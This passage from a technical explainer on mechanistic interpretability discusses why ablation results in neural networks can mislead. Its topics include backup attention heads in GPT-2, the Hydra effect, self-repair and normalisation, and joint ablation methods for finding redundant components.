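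A double dissociation also can't rule out the subspace illusion. In the two-entry example, deleting v changes only the logit for "are", so it could impair agreement and spare arithmetic even though the intact model never used v. A task that looks unaffected may also fail on other prompts. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which an intervention had no effect when one context value was below 0.75, but changed the answer when it was between 0.75 and 1. The spared task therefore needs to be tested on as wide a range of prompts as the impaired one.

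## If behaviour barely changes, was the concept unused?

A network may use a part even when deleting it has almost no effect on the network's behaviour. The part may matter only for a few inputs, in which case an average over all inputs hides the damage. Later parts of the network may also make up for the loss. Researchers ran into the first problem in image classifiers and the second in language models.

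### Single units in image classifiers

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) tested whether image classifiers depend heavily on units that respond mainly to one class of picture. It scored each unit's selectivity as (a − b)/(a + b), where a is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most and b is its average activity on all the others. A unit that averages 9 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.8.

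Morcos and colleagues then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's overall loss rose. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation with the rise in loss (0.095). In an 11-layer network that classifies small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, though this came mostly from the early layers. They concluded that trying to understand networks through their most selective units may mislead researchers.

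Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran the same kind of experiment but also measured accuracy on each class separately. In a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, deleting a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Deleting a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

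The two sets of results are compatible. When all 365 classes have the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so a 50-point drop in one class lowers it by only 50/365, or about 0.14 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, but found that selectivity predicts the largest drop in any single class quite well.

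The worst of 365 classes will always show some drop by chance, and a few unrelated classes improved slightly after a deletion. But chance wouldn't explain a drop of 50 points on 200 test images, or why the classes that lost accuracy matched what the unit responded to. More than half of the units in the network's last convolutional layer each lowered some class's accuracy by over 10 points when deleted. Deleting the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and deleting ten lowered it by more than 40, while deleting random units made almost no difference.

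Ablating a concept can barely change a model's average accuracy even when the model uses the concept. If the model needs the concept on only 1% of the test prompts, deleting it can lower average accuracy by at most one percentage point, even if the model then gets all of those prompts wrong. The experimenter needs to test prompts where the concept should matter and report those results separately.

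Redundancy makes single-unit results even harder to interpret. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a follow-up experiment in which deleting one unit at a time gave results consistent with those of Morcos and colleagues, but deleting many units together suggested that selectivity is useful. Other networks may not need selective units, since *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks trained with a penalty on selectivity could work without them.

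### Backup heads in GPT-2

The best-known case of a language model compensating for a deletion comes from the indirect object identification (IOI) task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" as the person John gave a drink to, and found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice in the sentence, and others then steer attention away from "John". Three heads called name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. On average, the intact model gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong one, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

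Since every kind of head in the circuit had several copies, Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They replaced the outputs of the three name movers they had found with averages, which should have ruined the model's performance, but the logit margin fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, now had the largest direct influence on the answer. In the intact model, four of these already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names about equally, and two mostly copied the wrong name.

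*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the experiment and measured the backups' response. Deleting the three name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of 0.28, while the eight backups' direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the experimenters held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, for a total loss of about 0.85, three times the loss from the deletion alone. Deleting the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times the combined damage of deleting each group separately.

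Measuring accuracy would have obscured even more, because the model would still choose the right name on nearly every prompt. A margin of 2.57 makes the right name 13 times as probable as the wrong one, and a margin of 2.29 makes it 10 times as probable.

MLP layers gave a similar result. When Wang and colleagues deleted any single MLP layer except the first, the model still did well on the task, but deleting all the layers after the first together left it unable to do the task.

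A circuit can also leave out the backups without any obvious loss. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without them, and its margin was within 0.1 of the full model's. They therefore added a completeness test, which deletes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compares the results. Without the name movers, the full model still does the task but the smaller circuit fails, so the circuit must be missing something. Even their 26-head circuit didn't fully pass. A targeted search found sets of heads whose deletion made the margins of the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin.

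### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely too heavily on any of them. Morcos and colleagues had already found that small image classifiers trained with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout lost little accuracy as long as the share of deleted units stayed below the dropout rate.

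McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a model trained without dropout. They tested the 7-billion-parameter model described earlier, a smaller relative of DeepMind's Chinchilla, on factual prompts. Dropout may still contribute to the backups in GPT-2, but it can't be necessary for compensation.

McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They repeated this with 15 replacement prompts because single replacements gave noisy results. Before and after each ablation, they measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's preferred answer. In a typical example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.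 Later MLP layers also compensated for the ablation, because they normally lower the preferred answer's logit and now lowered it less.

For each ablated layer, McGrath and colleagues compared the total change in all later layers with the direct effect that the ablation had removed. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, the later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was also very regular there, accounting for 92% of the variation in how later layers' contributions changed when layer 23 of 32 was ablated.

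Repair on this scale can change which layers look important. Suppose one layer contributes 2 logits and later layers restore 70% of them, while another contributes 1 logit and nothing replaces it. Ablating the first layer lowers the output by 0.6 logits, and ablating the second lowers it by 1. The first therefore looks less important, although it contributes twice as much. McGrath and colleagues warn that this is a problem for automatic searches that rank components by the effect of deleting them.

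The 70% figure applies to only part of the network. Early layers have large total effects but almost no direct effect on the answer, since they mostly prepare information for other layers. With so little direct effect to restore, this method can't show whether later layers compensate for the loss of an early one. The last layers have few layers after them that could compensate.

### Measuring self-repair

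Factual prompts and IOI sentences are narrow tests, and deleting a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They tested seven models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B, most of them on a million tokens. They defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

where the logit is that of the correct next token. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5. The ablation removes this, so the direct effect changes by −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The table applies the formula to other outcomes for the same head.

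| Change in logit | Self-repair | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | Nothing compensated |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Later parts made up for some of the loss |
| 0 | 0.5 | Later parts made up for all of it |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Later parts overcorrected |
| −0.8 | −0.3 | Later parts worked worse than before |

An experimenter who sees only the third outcome can't distinguish this head from one that does nothing.

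Each head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was greatest, just as one might check bedrooms separately when testing an image classifier. On these tokens, later parts of the network compensated for the loss of many individual heads in the later layers of every model they tested.

The repair was usually partial. Averaged over ordinary text, deleting a repaired head still caused a small but noticeable change in the logit. The repair also varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens there was hardly any, and on others the correct token's logit ended up higher than before the ablation. For one head in Pythia-410M, the direct effect was often large but had no clear relationship to the change in the logit. A rule such as "the model repairs 70% of any damage" would therefore be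 wrong for most individual predictions, and an experimenter can't correct an ablation score by scaling it up.

Repair is easier to interpret in logits than as a percentage, because percentages can become extreme when a head's direct effect is small. If the direct effect is 0.01 and the logit shifts by 0.1 for an unrelated reason, the formula gives a repair of about 1,000%. Rushing and Nanda found that such values often made averages of percentages meaningless.

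They are still fairly optimistic about circuit research. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so one of these can lose a good part of its measured effect and still stand out. Components near the cut-off are most at risk of being missed, especially if the model makes up for the loss of some much more than others.

### Do larger models hide more damage?

On the IOI task, compensation seems to hide less of an ablation's effect in larger models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, the researchers deleted enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. In a second run, they also held the main compensating heads at their original outputs.

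| Model size | Direct contribution removed | Fall in margin | Share repaired | Fall in margin with compensating heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 1.02 |

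A negative fall means the margin rose. The three smallest models did slightly better after losing heads that had been helping them, so a plain ablation would have suggested that these heads were useless or even harmful. The loss appears when the compensating heads are held fixed. In the smallest model, the margin then fell by 0.73, close to the 0.80 the deleted heads had contributed.

Null results from small models, which much of the early circuit research used, are therefore especially suspect. A null result from a larger model may be more informative, but the evidence comes from a single task, and the largest model tested has only 12 billion parameters. Larger models also still compensate. In the 12-billion-parameter model, holding only the backup heads fixed raised the damage from 0.58 to 0.88. The response involved many more heads than in the smaller models, and Gupta and colleagues suggest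 that some of the changes in these heads may cancel out.

Compensation can also follow partial damage. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in the smallest model to 4 bits, using a deliberately crude method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that, in an image model, the compensation by later layers depended on the deleted block's content and not just on the size of the disturbance. It compared ablations with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the block had computed. "Repair" may still be a misleading word for this compensation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that the compensating parts were already opposing the deleted signal in the intact model, and that deletion only removes what they were opposing.

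### What a null result supports

If an ablation barely changes the output, the rest of the model can produce nearly the same output without the deleted component, at least on the prompts tested. That is all an engineer needs to know before removing the component to make the model cheaper to run, but it doesn't settle whether the intact model was using the component.

Even the narrower conclusion is only as precise as the test. If a deletion changes none of 100 answers, the true rate of change could still be about 3%, since a 3% rate would produce no changes in 100 independent prompts about one time in twenty. Measuring logits as well as answers makes the test more sensitive. It also helps to run the same test on a deletion known to matter, because if that has no visible effect either, the test can't detect dependence.

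The next check is to compare total and direct effects. A large direct effect with a small total effect means that the component was contributing and something else compensated for its loss. If both are small, the component may be irrelevant, or it may supply information that later components can also get elsewhere. Deleting the component together with those other sources can distinguish the two cases, if the experimenter knows where the sources are. Holding later components at their original outputs isn't enough, because the deleted component would have had its effect through them.

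Repeated null results are much stronger evidence if they come from different kinds of test. If deleting a concept changes neither the logits nor the answers on prompts where it should matter, and probes can't find the concept in later layers afterwards, there is a reasonably good case that the model doesn't use it. Even then, another part of the network may have used the concept before the point where it was deleted.

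### Repaired answers and repaired concepts

Most of this evidence concerns attention heads and layers, and it measures repair by the score of the next token. It is less clear what happens when an experimenter deletes a concept. The self-repair formula works for a direction that directly affects the output. In the worked example at the start, deleting the concept removed 4.4 logits of direct effect. If later layers had responded and the logit had fallen by only 0.4, self-repair would have been 4.0. But many concepts in the middle of a network have little direct effect on any token, because they mainly provide input to later layers. Rushing and Nanda say they don't know whether their findings extend to this kind of role.

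A restored answer also doesn't show that the model has restored the concept. Suppose an experimenter deletes the concept "France" while a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the model still answers "Paris". Later layers may have recomputed "France" from the words "Eiffel Tower" and used it, or the model may have linked the tower directly to Paris without using "France". The output is the same in both cases, but the model depends on the concept only in the first. McGrath and colleagues raise, but don't answer, the question of whether the Hydra effect replaces missing features as well as missing logits.

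Some evidence suggests that models can rebuild ablated concepts. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) studies Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times in a row. Each loop tends to reconstruct the concepts in the previous one, so an ablation has to continue through all the remaining loops to be effective. Wang and Reid also found no effect when they deleted a single direction, but did find one when they deleted ten. Ouro was trained to produce a readable answer at the end of every loop, which probably encourages this reconstruction, so an ordinary transformer may do less of it.

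*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tested more conventional models and reports that, in all of them, deleting a concept's direction at the best single layer only partly suppressed the concept at the final layer. Deletions closer to the final layer suppressed it more, perhaps because fewer layers remained to rebuild it. Deleting at several layers might therefore work better, but the first deletion changes the activations that later layers receive, so a direction estimated from the intact model may no longer match the concept there. If some of the concept remains at the end, the model may have rebuilt it or the later deletions may have missed it.

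## Why do later parts of a model compensate?

Later parts of a model can hide a deletion in two different ways. They can supply something new when a component disappears, or they can stop cancelling what the component used to write. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy equation:

y = x + f(x, u)

Here u is the input, x is a component that copies the input, f is everything later in the network, and y is the output. An experimenter deletes x by setting it to 0. Two simple choices of f keep y exactly the same. With erasure, f is always −x. With replacement, f is 0 as long as x equals u, and u otherwise. For u = 3, the results are:

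| | x | f | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Erasure, x deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement, intact | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Replacement, x deleted | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Deleting x has a direct effect of −3 and a total effect of 0 in both networks, so the self-repair formula gives 3 for both. But before the deletion, x produced the whole output in the replacement network and made no net difference to the output in the erasure network.

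Real networks compensate only partly. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one reacts by subtracting 0.7x, which leaves 0.3x. If you delete the early component, the later one stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A backup that restores 70% of a lost signal would produce the same fall. You can distinguish the two only by what the later component writes in the intact model, which is −0.7x under erasure and nothing under replacement.

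A small total effect correctly measures the component's net contribution if the compensation is erasure, but it understates how much the intact model relied on the component if the compensation is replacement.

### Normalisation rescales what remains

Some compensation comes from the model's final normalization rather than from any attention head or MLP. Before a transformer converts its final residual stream into logits, it divides the vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so deleting the head makes the vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains.

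Rushing and Nanda work out the consequence for a head that has only the normalisation step after it. The new vector is the old one plus the change in the head's output, and dividing by S′ instead of S multiplies both parts by S/S′. Subtracting the original logit gives

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 12, the deleted head had a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5, because the 2% change in length offsets almost half of the head's direct effect.

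Pythia-160M is a good model for checking this because the attention and MLP parts of each layer run in parallel, so only normalisation follows the heads in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda ablated one of these heads and looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was greatest. S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head itself had been raising it.

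Rushing and Nanda conclude that normalisation explains up to around 30% of self-repair on average. They measured the repair from normalisation as a share of the head's direct effect, not of all repair. If a head's direct effect is 1 and later parts restore 0.5, with 0.3 coming from normalisation and 0.2 from elsewhere, then normalisation accounts for 30% of the direct effect but 60% of the repair. Rushing and Nanda also limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% to keep extreme values out of the average. They treat the result as a sign that normalisation matters, not as a precise estimate.

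The researchers had first assumed that models have mechanisms dedicated to repair. After finding that ordinary rescaling causes part of the repair, they suspected that other cases are also side effects of pushing a network into states that never occurred in training. An experimenter can remove the rescaling effect by holding S at its original value during the ablation.

### Neurons and heads that stop cancelling

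Erasure is common in late MLP layers. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, later attention layers did much of the compensating after early ablations. After ablations at layer 23, almost all the compensation came from MLP layers lowering the preferred answer's logit less than before, which doesn't fit the image of a Hydra growing new heads very well.

Rushing and Nanda traced erasure to individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and found the neuron that compensated most on each token. This neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation, even though the MLP layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit. A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, where each layer has 11,008 neurons, the most helpful one made up for at least 10% of an ablated head's direct effect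 in more than 40% of the cases examined.

The neurons responsible vary between prompts. In the Pythia experiment, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the last layer changed slightly, and many of these changes cancelled out. In Llama-7B, typically only the top-ranked neuron was an erasure neuron, so erasure can't be the whole explanation there.

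Attention heads can cancel earlier predictions too. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied L10H7, a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has already appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When they removed everything the head does except this copy suppression, 77% of its effect on the model's predictions on web text remained.

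Copy suppression helps compensate for deleting the name movers on the IOI task. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the sentence, so L10H7 and a similar head in layer 11 lower the logit for "Mary". When an experimenter deletes the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, and these two heads lower its logit less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task to these two heads.

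Much of the rest comes from backup name movers, which work differently:

| Head | When name movers predict "Mary" | When name movers are deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression | Attends more to "Mary" and lowers its logit | Attends less and lowers it less |
| Backup name mover | Attends less to "Mary" | Attends more and raises its logit |

Nobody has identified which part of the name movers' output the backups respond to. McDougall and colleagues removed the obvious candidate, the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit for "Mary", from the relevant input to the backups. Most of the backups hardly changed, so some other part of the output must control them.

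### Every ablation as a dose

These mechanisms seem unrelated, and Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that it does have one, which is that compensating components always respond to the signal in proportion to its strength, and an ablation only changes how much of it they receive.

To test this, the researchers needed to vary the signal gradually instead of deleting it. They asked Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B to judge whether statements were true or false, and paired every true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model they identified a "core" of one or two neurons that carried 53–57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

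They then defined a dose, λ (lambda), for the core's signal. Let m be the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two statements in a pair, and let Δ be its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. Setting the neuron to a value v gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0 it is at the midpoint, where it favours neither verdict. At λ = −1 it has the value from the opposite statement.

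Suppose a core neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, and its average over the whole dataset is 3.4. Standard replacement values then give these doses:

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Midpoint | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Other statement's value | 1 or 5 | −1 | −1 |
| Dataset mean | 3.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
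| Zero | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

Zeroing this neuron produces a stronger "false" signal than a real false statement would, instead of removing the signal. That signal is wrong for a true statement and exaggerated for a false one. Resampling gives a different dose for every donor prompt. Mean ablation is safer but still uneven, because pairs with a small Δ can receive large doses. For two of GPT-2's name mover heads on the IOI task, the median dose from mean ablation was about 0, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 8% of the prompt pairs with one head and 40% with the other.

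This could explain some of the noise in earlier measurements of self-repair, since each prompt received a dose that the experimenter neither chose nor measured. But the paper didn't repeat the experiments on ordinary text, where Rushing and Nanda had found the noise.

### Counterweights and relays

The researchers next measured what later parts of the model contribute at each dose. They chose directions, mostly single neurons, whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. For each one, they swapped in its activation from the other statement, under a matching dose, and recorded how much of the preference for the right verdict disappeared. They fitted this contribution, E, with a straight line:

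E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ (gamma) measures how the direction responds to the core's signal, and "own" is what the direction contributes when that signal is neutral. The paper calls the direction a relay if γ is positive, meaning it reinforces the core, and a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it works against the core.

A neuron in layer 31 of Mistral that promotes the word "false" has an own value of about −0.39 and a γ of about −0.40. Its contribution is therefore −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 at the neutral dose and 0.01 when the core's signal is reversed. At the neutral dose, the neuron still pushes against the right verdict, but less strongly than in the intact model. Someone who compared only these two conditions would see the contribution rise by 0.40 and might call this repair.

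Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for the whole network, because the researchers considered only directions with a readable connection to truth or falsity.

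They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then tested them at ½ and −½. On these held-out doses, R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, was 0.90 in Llama and Qwen, 0.80 in Gemma and 0.65 in Mistral. These results depend on giving true and false statements their own values. With a single value for both, Mistral's R² was −0.41, worse than guessing the average.

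The fit shows that the response is smooth and roughly linear, but not that a straight line is the correct form. The test doses lay between the fitted ones, where many smooth curves would fit well, and a quadratic had about a sixth of the line's squared error. Beyond λ = −1, the response levels off and the line no longer fits.

A similar pattern appeared on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, where other researchers had already chosen the task and identified the circuit. Here the core was two of the name movers, and the experiment could reach ten later heads in the circuit. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five that earlier work had labelled backups. L10H7, the copy-suppression head, had a slope of −0.89, about seven times the next largest.

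Of the three remaining heads, two barely responded. The third, the copy-suppression head in layer 11, had a curved response and seemed to receive much of the core's signal through L10H7. When the researchers controlled L10H7 together with the name movers, the third head's response became nearly straight, with R² rising from 0.41 to 0.97.

The IOI result is somewhat fragile. Without the measurement from the intact model, two of the seven heads failed the test, and a head in an earlier layer passed it even though the name movers can't influence that head.

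### Were the backups dormant?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* concludes that ablation releases an existing opposition instead of switching on a backup. The straight lines do count against a backup that stays off until the damage passes some threshold, since its contribution would be flat and then rise. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also found a graded response, with backups contributing more as the experimenters removed more name movers.

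But a component's contribution can follow a straight line even if the component was inactive beforehand. If own is 0.4 and γ is −0.4, the contribution is 0 in the intact model, 0.4 at the neutral dose and 0.8 when the signal is reversed. This component counts as a counterweight, although "dormant backup" describes it just as well. What the components do in the intact model is better evidence. The main examples in Gemma, Qwen and Mistral clearly oppose the right verdict before anyone changes the core, as the layer 31 neuron does. Several of the directions in Llama contribute almost nothing until the core's signal weakens.

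The word "counterweight" can also mislead on the IOI task. A head that adds 0.1 to the margin in the intact model and 0.2 at the neutral dose has a negative slope, although it never favours the wrong name. McDougall and colleagues found that backup name movers attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it. Calling these heads backups that the name movers partly suppress is as accurate as calling them counterweights. The two descriptions differ only in whether compensation needs a separate mechanism that detects damage, and the dose experiments show no sign of one.

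The models' weights provide some further support. If a counterweight is a permanent part of the network, the weights should connect the core to it. The researchers compared the direction each core neuron writes with the directions each later component reads. Components with better alignment had steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. Alignment predicts only the size of the slope, not its sign. It also correlated about as strongly with a component's contribution in the intact model, so the relationship isn't specific to compensation.

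The evidence so far covers only true-or-false verdicts at a single token and one circuit in a small model, and the selected cores carry only about half of the verdict. Open-ended writing, where many components may share a signal, could behave differently. The experiments also reversed a signal instead of deleting a component, so the conclusions about deletion assume that it behaves like the equivalent dose.

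### Why the normalisation estimates differ

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* also checked whether normalisation could explain the changes it measured. It tested one prominent counterweight neuron in each of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, using 50 pairs of statements per model. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in a neuron's contribution, and in half of the comparisons it would have changed the contribution in the opposite direction. At large enough doses, these neurons switched from opposing the right verdict to supporting it. Rescaling alone couldn't have caused this switch, because it multiplies the contribution by a positive number, which can't reverse its sign.

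The 4.5% doesn't contradict the earlier 30%, because the two figures measure different things:

| | Rushing and Nanda | *Every Ablation Is a Dose* |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Ordinary text, on tokens where the head matters most | True-or-false statements |
| Intervention | Replaces a head's output with unrelated output | Moves one or two neurons towards the opposite signal, and past it at high doses |
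| Figure | About 30% of the head's direct effect, with each token capped | At most 4.5% of the change in one later neuron's contribution |

The intervention probably matters most. Deleting a large output usually shortens the residual stream, but replacing it with an equally large opposite signal may not, and at high doses can lengthen it. The paper accepts that normalisation is a real cause of repair after deletions and says its own check doesn't apply to them. The lower figure is therefore no reason to stop controlling for normalisation in an ordinary ablation.

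### Why would training produce compensation?

Nobody deletes parts of a language model during normal use, so it is puzzling that training would protect against it. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, since models trained without it also compensate. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. But those models also use separate matrices for reading tokens in and producing logits, while GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference was responsible.

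McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may involve a "natural dropout". If weight updates occasionally break a component, a network that can work without it will lose less accuracy, and training may favour such networks. They present this as a conjecture, without direct evidence. One could look for evidence by checking copies of a model saved at different points in training to see whether components sometimes break and whether compensation grows afterwards.

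Rushing and Nanda discuss another possibility, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which compensation is a by-product of how the model normally works. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer adjusts it to reduce the remaining error. Several heads in different layers can do the same job, and the earliest one to do it also leaves a signal that the job is done. If an experimenter deletes that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job instead.

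Some direct evidence supports this. Backup name movers sometimes copy names on ordinary text, so they do more than replace ablated heads. They also start copying names on the IOI task when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read, before any head has copied the name. In GPT-2 Medium, Rushing and Nanda added one head's output to that same head's input. The head then contributed less to the correct token, and the reduction grew when they added three or five times the output, as you'd expect if the output signals that the work is already done.

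Other heads don't fit the iterative inference explanation. Some contribute more when they receive their own output, and Rushing and Nanda report informally that heads which look up the previous token, or continue a repeated sequence, don't seem to have backups. Some steps in the IOI circuit also appear to need specialised heads that later layers can't easily replace. Iterative inference may explain compensation for simple steps near the output, such as copying a name, better than for the intermediate steps before them.

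Compensation by erasure may need no special explanation if the erasing components are useful in the intact model. McDougall and colleagues suggest that copy-suppression heads correct earlier heads that copy words too readily, or keep the model from becoming overconfident. Supporting the second idea, removing the direct effect of L10H7 changed GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident overall. They also consider whether the heads counteract a tendency to repeat the current token, which can arise when a model uses the same matrix for input and output. That can't be the only reason, because similar heads exist in Pythia, which uses separate matrices.

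Whatever the cause, it seems to operate during pretraining, when the model learns to predict text. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* found the same compensating neurons in all four models before instruction tuning. In Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, these neurons restored 11–27% of the lost preference for the right verdict before instruction tuning and only 6–11% after. Instruction tuning therefore didn't create the compensation, but the result doesn't favor natural dropout or iterative inference, since either could operate during pretraining.

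## How can hidden backups be found?

The most direct way to expose a backup is joint ablation, which means deleting several components in the same run. In the IOI experiment from *Conditional Co-Ablation*, deleting GPT-2 small's name movers and backups together did nearly twice the damage expected from deleting them separately.

The difference between single and joint deletions can be much larger. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) compared the two in ten small transformers trained to sort. In one, single deletions slightly raised accuracy on average, but deleting the same components together lowered it from 73% to zero. In another, single deletions lowered accuracy by 9 points and the joint deletion lowered it by 14.

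Joint ablation works only if the experimenter deletes the right components together. Ten components form 45 pairs and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets in total, few enough to test all of them. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 487,344 triples, about 3.8 trillion sets of eight, and roughly 2 × 10⁴³ subsets in total.

Nobody knows a fast method that always works. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses blocking sets. Altering a blocking set breaks any circuit that leaves out all of its members, so the smallest working circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. Finding that circuit this way requires solving an NP-complete problem, though modern solvers can often solve it in practice. However, the smallest circuit can omit backups. If A and B can each do the same job, they form a blocking set together, and the smallest circuit includes only one of them.

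*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020), a neuroscience paper, proves that finding the smallest sets of neurons whose removal abolishes a behaviour is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The result doesn't transfer directly to transformers, because the proof relies on circuits that are hard even to simulate, whereas running a transformer once is easy.

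### Interaction terms

Let effect(a) be the fall in output when an experimenter deletes component a, and effect(a, b) the fall when both a and b are missing. Their interaction is

I(a, b) = effect(a, b) − effect(a) − effect(b)

| Components | effect(a) | effect(b) | effect(a, b) | I(a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, adding 3 and 2 to the output | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Redundant, either one sufficient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
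| Both necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The same formula works for groups. In the IOI experiment, deleting the name movers causes a drop of 0.28 logits, deleting the backups causes a drop of 0.30, and deleting both groups causes a drop of 1.30, so the interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72.

A positive interaction doesn't always indicate a backup, because the interaction also depends on where you measure the effects. In the earlier logistic example, two features each added 6 to a unit's input. Ablating either one lowers the input by 6 and ablating both lowers it by 12, so they don't interact there. At the unit's output, ablating either one lowers the value by only about 0.02, because the output was close to its maximum, but ablating both lowers it by about 0.88. The interaction is therefore about 0.88 − 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.84. Logits are usually better to measure than probabilities for this reason,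 though later layers can saturate in the same way.

Interactions can also involve more than two components. For three, the formula is

I(a, b, c) = effect(a, b, c) − effect(a, b) − effect(a, c) − effect(b, c) + effect(a) + effect(b) + effect(c)

A search limited to pairs of components can miss backups. Suppose any one of three components is enough to produce an output of 1. The output stays at 1 until all three are deleted, so every pairwise interaction is 0 and the three-way interaction is 1.

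### Conditional co-ablation

Conditional co-ablation avoids testing every subset by starting from components already known to do the task, called the primary set. The experimenter deletes each remaining component twice, once in the intact model and once after deleting the whole primary set. The score is the difference:

score(u) = size of u's effect without the primary set − size of u's effect with it

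The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability under the intact model. A change that shifts every logit equally counts as zero, since it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

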